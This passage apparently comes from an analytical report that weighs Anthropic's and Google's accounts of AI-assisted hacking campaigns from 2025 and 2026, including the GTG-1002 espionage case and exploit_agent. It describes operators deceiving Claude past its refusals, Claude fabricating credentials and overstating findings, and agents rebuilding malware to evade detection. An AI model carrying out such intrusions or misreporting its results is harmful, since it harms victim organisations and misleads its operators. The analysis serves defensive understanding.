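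Small groups have extorted large numbers of organisations in much the same way. Law360's *Canadian Man Cops To Extensive Hacking, Extortion Scheme* summarises the guilty plea of a man who, with accomplices, broke into the networks of more than 165 organisations and threatened to leak what they had stolen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026) reports that a 22-year-old former soldier received a 70-month sentence in September 2026 for conspiring to hack into telecommunications companies' databases and extort the companies. Neither summary mentions AI. These cases show that criminals could already use this method against this many victims, but not whether one person could have done so alone, because both men had accomplices.

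Ordinary software would have done some of the work. GTG-2002 ran Claude Code on a standard operating system for security testers that comes with many attack tools, and scanners could check thousands of systems automatically long before language models existed. Claude probably made more difference after the theft. One person would be slow to read the accounts, contracts and personnel files of many unfamiliar organisations and turn them into threats specific to each, and ordinary scripts are bad at this.

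This hacker, then, probably used Claude in place of helpers more than in place of expertise. Klein similarly told The Verge that one sophisticated person could now do what might once have taken a team of them. Under the definition Anthropic adopted in 2026, this would be uplift in speed and scale. How much extra harm it caused is unknown, partly because nobody has published what the victims paid.

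The opening summary of the August report also mentions people with few technical skills who used AI for complex operations. Anthropic did not report that a novice broke into 17 organisations, though readers who combine this claim with the extortion case may think it did. The person behind the extortion was sophisticated, and the seller who lacked technical skills has no known victims.

### Outside confirmation and reactions

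No victim, security company or police force appears to have publicly confirmed the extortion case, and no arrest or charge seems to have followed. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't easily match its account to known break-ins. It did share technical indicators with the authorities and other partners, who may have privately checked parts of its account. The Japan Times and AFP relied on Anthropic for details of the attack.

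The seller's case is easier to check because Anthropic reproduced some of the forum advertisements. They are good evidence that someone offered ransomware for sale, but they can't show whether Claude wrote it or whether the seller could have written it without help.

Many security experts accepted the report's claims. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, Schneier (2025) called the extortion case "scary" and a significant advance on what had been possible a few years earlier. A commenter on the post suspected Anthropic of overselling its agent's role and asked whether the seller's malware worked at all. ITPro said Anthropic sounded "almost impressed" by the extortionist.

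The article excerpted in Briefly's *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware* suggests a different motive, that Anthropic published the report to reassure governments that it could control misuse, so that they would not regulate Claude as a dangerous weapon. The article also compares banning accounts to whack-a-mole. Anthropic could have had either motive, or both, and either might have affected what it emphasised. But neither suspicion is evidence that Anthropic got the facts wrong.

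Anthropic does not appear to have answered these doubts directly. Klein said the company's safeguards were robust and that determined attackers sometimes try to evade them. Anthropic also predicted that such attacks would become more common, and in September 2026 it described several more extortionists who had used Claude.

The experts AFP interviewed disagreed about who would benefit most from these tools. Rodrigue Le Bayon, who heads the emergency response team at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, expected them to help existing criminals get more done and so reach more victims, but not to create a new population of hackers. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, another security company, thought that people who can't code would become a greater threat. He had never developed malware but had got several chatbots to write a password stealer, though Claude and Gemini refused. However,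 he had ten years' experience in cybersecurity, so his success doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

GTG-2002 is the kind of attacker Le Bayon had in mind, and GTG-5004 is closer to Simonovich's. The August report supports Le Bayon more, since GTG-2002 stole data from real organisations and used it for extortion, while GTG-5004 is known only to have offered a product for sale.

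## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, and its critics

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after publishing the extortion case, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group had handed far more of the work to Claude than the hackers in the extortion case had. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed "a handful" of break-ins, including at major technology companies and government agencies, but did not name the victims.

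On 13 November Anthropic published a full report and a shorter summary for general readers. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In the summary, it called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

Some accounts made the campaign sound bigger than it was. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a few of them. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the group had breached at least 30. MITRE's ATT&CK entry for the campaign lists data theft among the operations at "approximately 30 entities".

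### How the operation worked

The attackers first built a framework to run the operation. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that an operator started it by entering a target and clicking a button. The framework gave small technical tasks to several instances of Claude Code and connected those instances to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving AI models access to tools.

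Most of the tools were open-source programs for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find the weak points. Claude ran these tools, read the results and chose what to try next. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work for criminals and spies, but the operators deceived it about who they were and what the work was for. The attack went on long enough to set off Anthropic's detection systems.

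It is unclear how much of the coordination Claude did. Anthropic calls the campaign "AI-orchestrated" in the report's title, and in one passage of the full report describes Claude as the system that broke each attack into tasks. But in the same part of the report, Anthropic writes that the framework's own logic kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. If ordinary code did this, people had settled the order of the phases before any attack began.

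### Where people approved the next step

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. Claude worked with the least supervision in the later phases, but people still made several important decisions.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose each target and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
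| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the break-in |
| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Collected passwords and keys, and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence | Approved what to take |
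| 6. Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic timed two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review.

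Ten minutes is not long to check several hours of technical work, so some of these approvals may have been close to automatic. But Anthropic doesn't say how often an operator rejected a plan or told Claude to do something else. Its report is consistent with operators who approved every proposed attack or with operators who stopped half of them and so had far more control.

What Claude could do without human approval is also less clear than the table suggests. Claude tested its code against the target's systems before anyone approved what Anthropic calls "active exploitation", so in some sense the attack had already started. People authorise the use of stolen credentials to move through a network in one passage, but only access to "particularly sensitive systems" in another. In the database example, Claude created an account that would let the attackers return, then downloaded the results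 to a "local system", before the operator approved what to steal. The report does not specify whether that system belonged to the attackers or the victim.

### Invented results and a correction

Claude made mistakes that a human colleague probably would not have made. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

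Anthropic's full report makes Claude's errors sound more serious than its summary does. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", but in the summary that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" invented credentials or overstated what it had found. Most readers will have seen only the summary. Neither document gives an error rate, so it's impossible to tell how much of the time Claude saved was spent checking its work.

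The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the summary's claim that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The first figure was perhaps a thousand times too high. The full report had the slower rate from the start, so this looks like a mistake in summarising rather than a flaw in the investigation. But it exaggerated the speed that Anthropic was presenting as evidence of autonomy.

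Even the corrected rate is good evidence that nobody was typing or approving each command. It is weaker evidence of intelligence, because ordinary scanning programs can also send many requests per second. Anthropic adds that Claude read much more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic's best-known finding is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic describes that work in several ways. In the full report, it applies the figure to "tactical operations" in one place and "all tactical work" in another, and attributes 10 to 20% of "total effort" to people. In the summary, AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". That is a broader category, since it includes choosing the targets, which most people would not call tactical work.

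The share of an operation attributed to AI depends on what is counted. Suppose an operation consists of 1,000 actions, of which 990 are automated commands from an AI agent and 10 are human decisions. By count, the AI did 99% of the operation, even though people chose the target, approved the break-in and picked the files to steal.

Suppose also that the commands took nine hours to run, the decisions took one hour, and people had spent 90 hours building the framework beforehand.

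| What is counted in the hypothetical | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Actions | 99% |
| Choices of target and theft | 0% |
| Hours during the attack | 90% |
| Hours, including building the framework | 9% |

If the attackers then used the same framework on 30 targets, with the same number of hours for each, the AI's share of total hours would rise from 9% to 69%. If an ordinary scanner with no AI had sent the 990 commands, automation would still account for 99% of the actions.

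Anthropic doesn't say which denominator it used for the 80 to 90% figure. It bases the figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", which suggests that investigators looked at activity in Claude's logs. But the other numbers it published don't produce that range. If Anthropic had compared thousands of requests with the "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in its summary, the AI's share would have been over 99%. In the two timed examples, pairing the shorter times with each other and the longer times with each other gives the AI about 95 to 97% of the hours. People may have done more of the work in other parts of the operation. The figure may also be the investigators' rounded judgement, which would be reasonable but would deserve less weight than a measurement.

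Anthropic gives the figure of four to six decisions "per hacking campaign". It writes in the full report that operators "began campaigns by inputting a target", so the figure probably applies to each target. Across 30 targets, the total could be as many as 180 decisions, though many attacks presumably failed before the later decisions came up.

It is unclear exactly what Anthropic counted, but it seems to have left out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and took the most human effort. He also said that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", a more modest description than the summary's.

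Most outside experts doubted the percentage more than the underlying account. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked like "a hybrid model", with the AI coordinating tasks under human direction. In The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute saw a shift towards automation but thought the operation still relied on people for key parts.

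Klein told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about 10 people. This estimate is more useful than the percentage because it is a direct claim about uplift, but Klein didn't explain how Anthropic arrived at it or how many people GTG-1002 had. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and believes it handed its access to other teams, so more than one person probably worked on the campaign.

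### What Anthropic added in June 2026

In their study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues wrote that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in multiple countries. The November report doesn't use the term "critical infrastructure" for any of the victims. The difference may not mean that Anthropic had found new victims, since the US government counts the chemical, financial and information technology industries as critical infrastructure.

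The study describes one intrusion in more detail. Claude scanned dozens of systems reachable from the internet and broke in through a flaw in a public web server. Inside, it found administrators' portals, databases and log servers. It collected keys and other credentials and used them to spread through the victim's cloud systems. It changed its approach when it encountered unexpected security arrangements. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records and documents describing how the victim's systems fitted together.

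The final download to the attackers' own machine was "human-directed". This helps clarify the passage in the November report where Claude seemed to download data before anyone approved the theft. At least in the case described in June, the AI prepared the data and a person had it sent out. Guru and colleagues conclude that the operator probably kept control of the consequential decisions, which is close to what Mitrokotsa and Corera had argued.

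Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, based on its own assessments of the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact. The score shows how seriously Anthropic takes the case, but it isn't independent evidence for Anthropic's account. The number of techniques is more informative. GTG-1002 used 30 across 13 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics, but dozens of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk each used about as many techniques. The group that attacked Vietnam had used Claude in 12 tactics, mostly as an adviser. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to GTG-1002's scaffolding, which let Claude carry out successive stages by itself.

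### No indicators of compromise and no named victims

Critics most often complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise and wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC (*AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*) that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence. djnn, a pseudonymous offensive security specialist, also complained that little of the report was verifiable. According to The Stack, Anthropic did not name the open-source tools.

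Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others it had agreements with, but did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers the complaint that the report was useless to defenders. But private sharing does not help a hospital or small company outside those agreements, or a reader trying to decide whether to believe Anthropic.

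It is also unclear how useful the indicators would have been. Beaumont himself wrote that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), which reposted part of Anthropic's summary, wondered whether defenders needed indicators at all for an attack that used so little custom malware. The commenter also paraphrased the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins as saying that most organisations mainly need better basic defences. But an attacker who uses common tools still has to run them from somewhere, and the addresses of GTG-1002's servers would have let organisations search their own records for the group.

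The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about UTA0388, another group with suspected links to China. Volexity gave technical indicators, so others could check whether the attacks had happened. But it had to infer the use of AI from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign, and it acknowledged that no single sign was conclusive. Anthropic had direct records of the AI's work, but nothing public connected those records to a victim.

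Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked, in a post that CyberScoop quoted, which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated and how often people had to step in. Prompts and examples of failures would have helped defenders prepare, even without victims' names.

The June study addresses a small part of this criticism. It describes the route of an intrusion in enough detail for a security specialist to judge its plausibility, and some of those details would be hard to invent. It still includes no public indicators of compromise, named victims or count of failures. MITRE's catalogue entry doesn't supply the missing evidence either, since it takes its list of techniques from Anthropic's report.

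Some prominent people accepted the report anyway. At a conference that Breaking Defense (2025) covered, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, went straight to asking "what are we going to do about it?" The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* announced "the dawn of a new era in cyber warfare". Their trust supports Anthropic's claims only to the extent that they had evidence of their own, and the Council was summarising Anthropic's account.

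### The attribution to China

In the report, Anthropic gave no grounds for its attribution. SC Media wrote that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated it, but did not conclude that Anthropic was wrong. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence", The Star reported. China's government routinely rejects such accusations, so these responses aren't much evidence either way.

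Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what Anthropic would expect China's Ministry of State Security to want. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and were inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

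The overlap with known infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these reasons, but outsiders can't assess it without the addresses. The working hours are weaker evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and an attacker could easily keep Chinese hours as a disguise. The holiday narrows the possibilities somewhat more. Together, these clues make a Chinese group likely, but the public can't tell from them why Anthropic was highly confident that a state had sponsored it. MITRE uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

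Some critics thought a Chinese state group would not have used Claude. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why China's hackers would need Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group would build a private tool, because a big American company was likely to notice the group's activity. Saade suggested that the hackers might have wanted publicity, as a message to Washington.

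Using Claude may have been meant as a hidden message, but ordinary motives are enough to explain it. Chinese groups had already used ChatGPT and Gemini, and another had used Claude for nine months against Vietnam. Hackers often take risks to get a better tool, and can open new accounts when they lose old ones. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* offers another explanation, which is that many Chinese hacking groups work like businesses, attacking a wide range of organisations and selling what they steal to the government and other customers. Such a contractor would care about cost and volume, and might not have access to the state's best private models.

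The June study adds nothing on attribution, so that objection stands. The objection matters a great deal to anyone deciding how to respond to China, but it has little bearing on what Claude did, which would be the same if the operators had been somewhere else.

### Whether Claude could have done this

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when other users have to deal with refusals, flattery and hallucinations.

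This question confuses Claude's share of the work, which Anthropic estimated, with its success rate, which Anthropic did not. An agent can send nine-tenths of the commands in an operation and still fail at most of what it tries, and Claude did produce false results. The attackers had also put considerable effort into their framework, unlike most people who are annoyed with a chatbot.

CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had built a comparable framework earlier in 2025, which used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. A year after Anthropic's report, Google reported an attack that AI ran from end to end. Neither case confirms Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, but they make it hard to dismiss as technically impossible.

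But Tentler was right that reliability matters. Without knowing how often Claude refused, got stuck or made something up, readers can't tell whether the operators had a dependable agent or an unreliable one that they could run many times.

### Whether existing tools could have done the same

Beaumont told Ars Technica that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". The article compares AI with the Metasploit toolkit, as Google had, and argues that such toolkits were useful but didn't meaningfully increase hackers' capabilities or the severity of their attacks. Mitrokotsa thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

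Anthropic agrees with part of this. It wrote in the full report that the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools and that their own programming went into connecting them. This concerned Anthropic because other groups could do the same without inventing anything. However, those groups would need a custom framework, which makes this less worrying, at least until someone sells or publishes one.

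Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, gave the best reply. He told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary" and that the new part was an AI largely directing the sequence. A script follows the steps its author foresaw. On an unfamiliar system, it usually stops or continues uselessly until a person reads the output and decides what to do. Claude read the output and chose the next step itself.

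Just Security points instead to the campaign's speed, with reconnaissance, exploitation and analysis done faster than any human team could manage. This is a weaker defence, since scanners already did reconnaissance faster than people. Speed is more impressive in work that previously required a person, such as reading a stolen database and deciding which parts were valuable.

The June study helps Anthropic most on this point. The November report described Claude's autonomous work only in general terms, while the June study describes Claude adapting to systems it had not expected and using what it found in one place to reach another. If this account is accurate, existing scripts could have done many of the individual steps, but a person would have had to connect them. This supports the claim that Claude increased the campaign's speed and scale, but it doesn't show that GTG-1002 could reach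 any victim that a skilled team with ordinary tools could not.

### The low success rate

If "a handful" means three to five, GTG-1002 broke into 10 to 17% of its targets. Ars Technica questioned the value of removing people from the process when so few attacks worked, and asked whether more traditional methods would have done better.

Nobody can answer the second question, because there is no comparable campaign without AI. Large technology companies and government agencies are among the best-defended targets, and a human team might have failed against most of them too. The count is also a minimum, because Anthropic included only intrusions it could validate and may have banned the accounts before the attackers finished. A company inventing a frightening story would probably have claimed more successes. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought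 the report was probably overstated but listed the small number of successes among the details that "ring true".

A campaign with a low success rate can still be worthwhile if each attempt takes little human effort. By Anthropic's figures, an operator spent minutes at a time on work that took Claude hours, so a failed attack wasted little of the operator's time. One success at a government agency could make up for many failures. But this argument depends on how long the operators spent checking false results, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

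The June study confirms that the successes included government targets in more than one country, but doesn't give a new count of successes. This finding makes the successes look more serious but doesn't show that the method was efficient. Ars Technica's objection therefore still applies to the claim that AI made these hackers more effective than a conventional team, but not to the claim that AI can carry out most of an intrusion.

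### Commercial and political motives

Anthropic sells Claude to the security teams it warned in the report. It advised them to try AI for defence and argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense". Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "a marketing stunt" in a post quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Another consultant described it in The Stack as "90% Flex 10% Value".

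The Stack also recalled a 2024 claim by Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, that one of the company's models could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. That is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's claims about what its models can do. It is less relevant to whether break-ins happened. Anthropic says it validated them and told the affected organisations.

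After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that try to shape regulation to their own advantage. LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The Decoder noted that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

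LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta had invested heavily in models that anyone can download. GTG-1002 is also an awkward case against such models, because the group used a closed one, but others still used it that way. Just Security argued that Anthropic could discover and stop the hackers only because they had used a proprietary model, and that attackers would move to open-source models with little or no oversight. So LeCun had reason to expect the report to count against open models, whatever Anthropic intended.

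The report also includes details that a marketing department would rather omit. Hackers had bypassed Claude's safeguards and used it to steal from large companies and governments, and Claude had then given the hackers false information. Anthropic could still have decided that the publicity was worth the embarrassment. Its motives better explain why it chose that headline and led with a percentage it didn't define than why the campaign existed.

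## Case series from 2026: AI agents used by states, criminals and activists

In September 2026, Anthropic argued that GTG-1002's way of working had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. That would make it harder to dismiss GTG-1002 as one unusual group, or as one team of analysts reading too much into its logs. Anthropic's hacking cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve Russian spies, extortionists, computing students in China and a French-speaking activist. Anthropic says the cases were unconnected.

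Several groups with different aims and tools handed most of an intrusion to Claude, which makes the series more convincing than a single case. One case alone might have reflected something peculiar to the group's framework or to the way investigators counted its actions. But the same company chose and interpreted all of these cases, so a single mistake could affect them all. Google's 2026 reports are a better check, because GTIG worked partly from victims' networks and an attacker's exposed server.

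The groups differed in how much they left to AI. The Russian spies kept the most control.

### Russian spies who automated their malware repairs

Anthropic calls the Russian group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group was mainly interested in Ukraine and military drones. It stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

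Some targets were hard to reach directly, so the group broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels and tried to infect the devices of guests with ties to Ukraine. Microsoft had described these hotel attacks in July.

AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if one did, changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Other automated workflows set up phishing websites and sent phishing emails. Claude also ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People intervened mostly to refine the workflows, but a person made each targeting decision.

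Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, who used to slow an attacker down whenever they learned to recognise a tool. It rightly qualifies this with "at least in theory", since it doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how often the new version escaped detection on a victim's machine. The argument is also about static detection, which recognises malware by known features. Products that watch how a program behaves may be harder to evade this way.

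The number of targets is imprecise too. Anthropic puts the total at "more than 20" organisations, but also says the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

### Students who searched for flaws around the clock

GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking group probably based in Changsha. Anthropic identified two of its members as computing undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that some of what the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence, but doesn't say that a state directed it.

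The group had Claude study security products and network equipment, suggest where flaws might be, write code to exploit them and test the code on copies in a lab. The work continued while the members were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. Anthropic doesn't say whether the products' makers confirmed any of the flaws. The group then tried to exploit the same kinds of network equipment at government organisations in several countries, but Anthropic reports no result from those attempts.

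The group targeted about 50 organisations. It also took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. People usually took part once a workflow had found a way in, or when they had a weak or stolen password to use.

Two passages in Anthropic's description of these break-ins are hard to reconcile. Anthropic writes that the group's hands-on work was "exclusively" against victims in China, but it also reports a theft of records in Southeast Asia. The agents may have taken those records unattended, which would make this one of the most autonomous thefts in the series. Or Anthropic may have worded one of the passages carelessly.

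### A lone activist

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic, which calls the activist GTG-50029, tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14.

That is a third of the targets, a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, but a think tank's website is usually much easier to break into than a large technology company.

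The activist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, some of which included people's political opinions. The activist also stole details of party donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. The activist combined this with data from older leaks to build a dark web search engine with tens of millions of rows, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

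Anthropic places this case among the most autonomous it describes. The activist used a framework that managed several AI agents, which explored the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different models. But parts of Anthropic's account sound more like a programmer working with an assistant. In a single session, the activist worked with Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites.

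### Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, each with its own tools. A reader who adds up the results under this label will therefore overestimate what one criminal did with Claude.

One French-speaking affiliate ran a pipeline that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In most of its confirmed breaches, the affiliate gained access through this pipeline or a similar search for stolen developer credentials.

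Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did "nearly all of the work" but doesn't define what it counted as work. It also didn't define this for the 80 to 90% figure in the GTG-1002 case.

The affiliates also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the victim to pay. Anthropic says they also accessed an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but it does not say they copied all of them.

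In these cases, the operator typically gave the agents a goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen password, and let them work out how the victim's systems were arranged. Anthropic thinks the operators often may not have understood those systems themselves. This resembles the "vibe hacking" of 2025, but more of the work ran in parallel.

### Google's agent cases

Google reported its own cases in May, September and November. In May, it described a suspected Chinese group that used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike recorded its findings and chose its next scanning tool, while Strix looked for flaws and checked them. Google didn't report a break-in, so the case is evidence only that attackers were trying agents on real targets.

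In the September case, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant investigators traced a campaign to someone who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and was probably after money. The intruder gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared instructions, and used it to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that agents managed the scanning, fixed problems and changed network addresses without help, and that the campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

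It is unclear whether the six hours include the original break-in. ITPro's opening sentence includes it, but SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) quotes a passage from Google that mentions only planning, building and running the campaign. The intruder had written the playbooks beforehand. As with GTG-1002's framework, the preparation may have taken much longer than the attack.

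The press also disagreed about who did it. SecurityWeek attributed it to TeamPCP, a group that Google tracks for attacks on open-source software, while ITPro and SiliconANGLE treated TeamPCP as a separate subject. TeamPCP was already experienced, so if SecurityWeek is right, the case shows less about what AI can do for a newcomer.

CyberInsider reports that GTIG considered the campaign important for its speed and independence but saw no new hacking technique in it. In the same report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. One Chinese-linked group had used Gemini to design a framework for early intrusion work, but according to SiliconANGLE, the group only attempted to build it.

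Google's position changed in November. *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* describes a system Google calls exploit_agent, which investigators found on an exposed server. The system compares the code of widely used programs before and after an update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and runs it against computers that don't yet have the update. Otto reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group believes this was the first attack to run from start to finish without human involvement.

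The claim that no humans were involved applies only to the run from software update to intrusion, because people built the system and turned it on. A person must have set up exploit_agent, and a configuration file included instructions on where to enter the keys for the AI models. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, an article for The Hill, reports that Google's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

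The results are also uncertain. Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Matthews and Otto both mention stolen data on the server, but it also held scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, and neither article makes clear which tool took the data. Google acknowledged that some AI-written exploits failed and that autonomous tools often leave traces that defenders can recognise.

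Failure seems common elsewhere too. In October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. By Google's count, attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, up from a monthly rate of 11 earlier in 2026 and eight in 2025. We would expect such a rise if AI were helping attackers find flaws, but the count doesn't separate out the flaws that AI found.

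### Autonomy is a poor measure of harm

The first of Anthropic's two caveats about its own cases is that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to attack, how to make money from the results and whether the results were good. Exploit_agent may have chosen individual victims itself, since it could presumably attack any suitable unpatched computer, although its operator seems to have favoured French websites.

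The second caveat is that an attack's autonomy is separate from the harm it does. GTG-10007 ran 13 agents on a schedule without human supervision, but they collected public material such as American military web pages. GTG-20006 had a person choose each target, and it stole from governments and drone makers. Anthropic writes that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

So a ranking by autonomy doesn't show which attackers to worry about most. Anthropic thinks autonomy matters mainly because it lowers the cost of each attempt while leaving the possible reward about the same. If so, targets that were once too small become worth attacking, and the extra victims should mostly be small organisations. This prediction is sensible, but it can't be tested with cases chosen for being notable, since an attack on a small shop would probably not be included.

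### Frameworks that anyone can download

By 2026, attackers could download public frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of the scaffolding GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves. Anthropic says that two of the attackers it describes, including the lone activist, used such frameworks.

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco's threat research unit Talos, found more than 700 copies of PentAGI that anyone could reach over the internet. The count doesn't show how many belonged to criminals, because security testers also use frameworks like it with permission.

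ARTEX spread especially quickly. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 for authorised testing, and criminals and groups linked to China were using it within weeks. The operator enters a target and an objective, one agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on defending against ARTEX and similar frameworks.

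ARTEX's author withdrew the tool on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use. One copy contained a backdoor, which may have given someone else access to some would-be attackers' own systems.

Attackers have also adopted Cairn, a general problem-solving framework that works well for hacking. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three threat actors had used it. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) found more than 20 exposed control panels that probably belonged to malicious users, and many that seemed to belong to legitimate testers.

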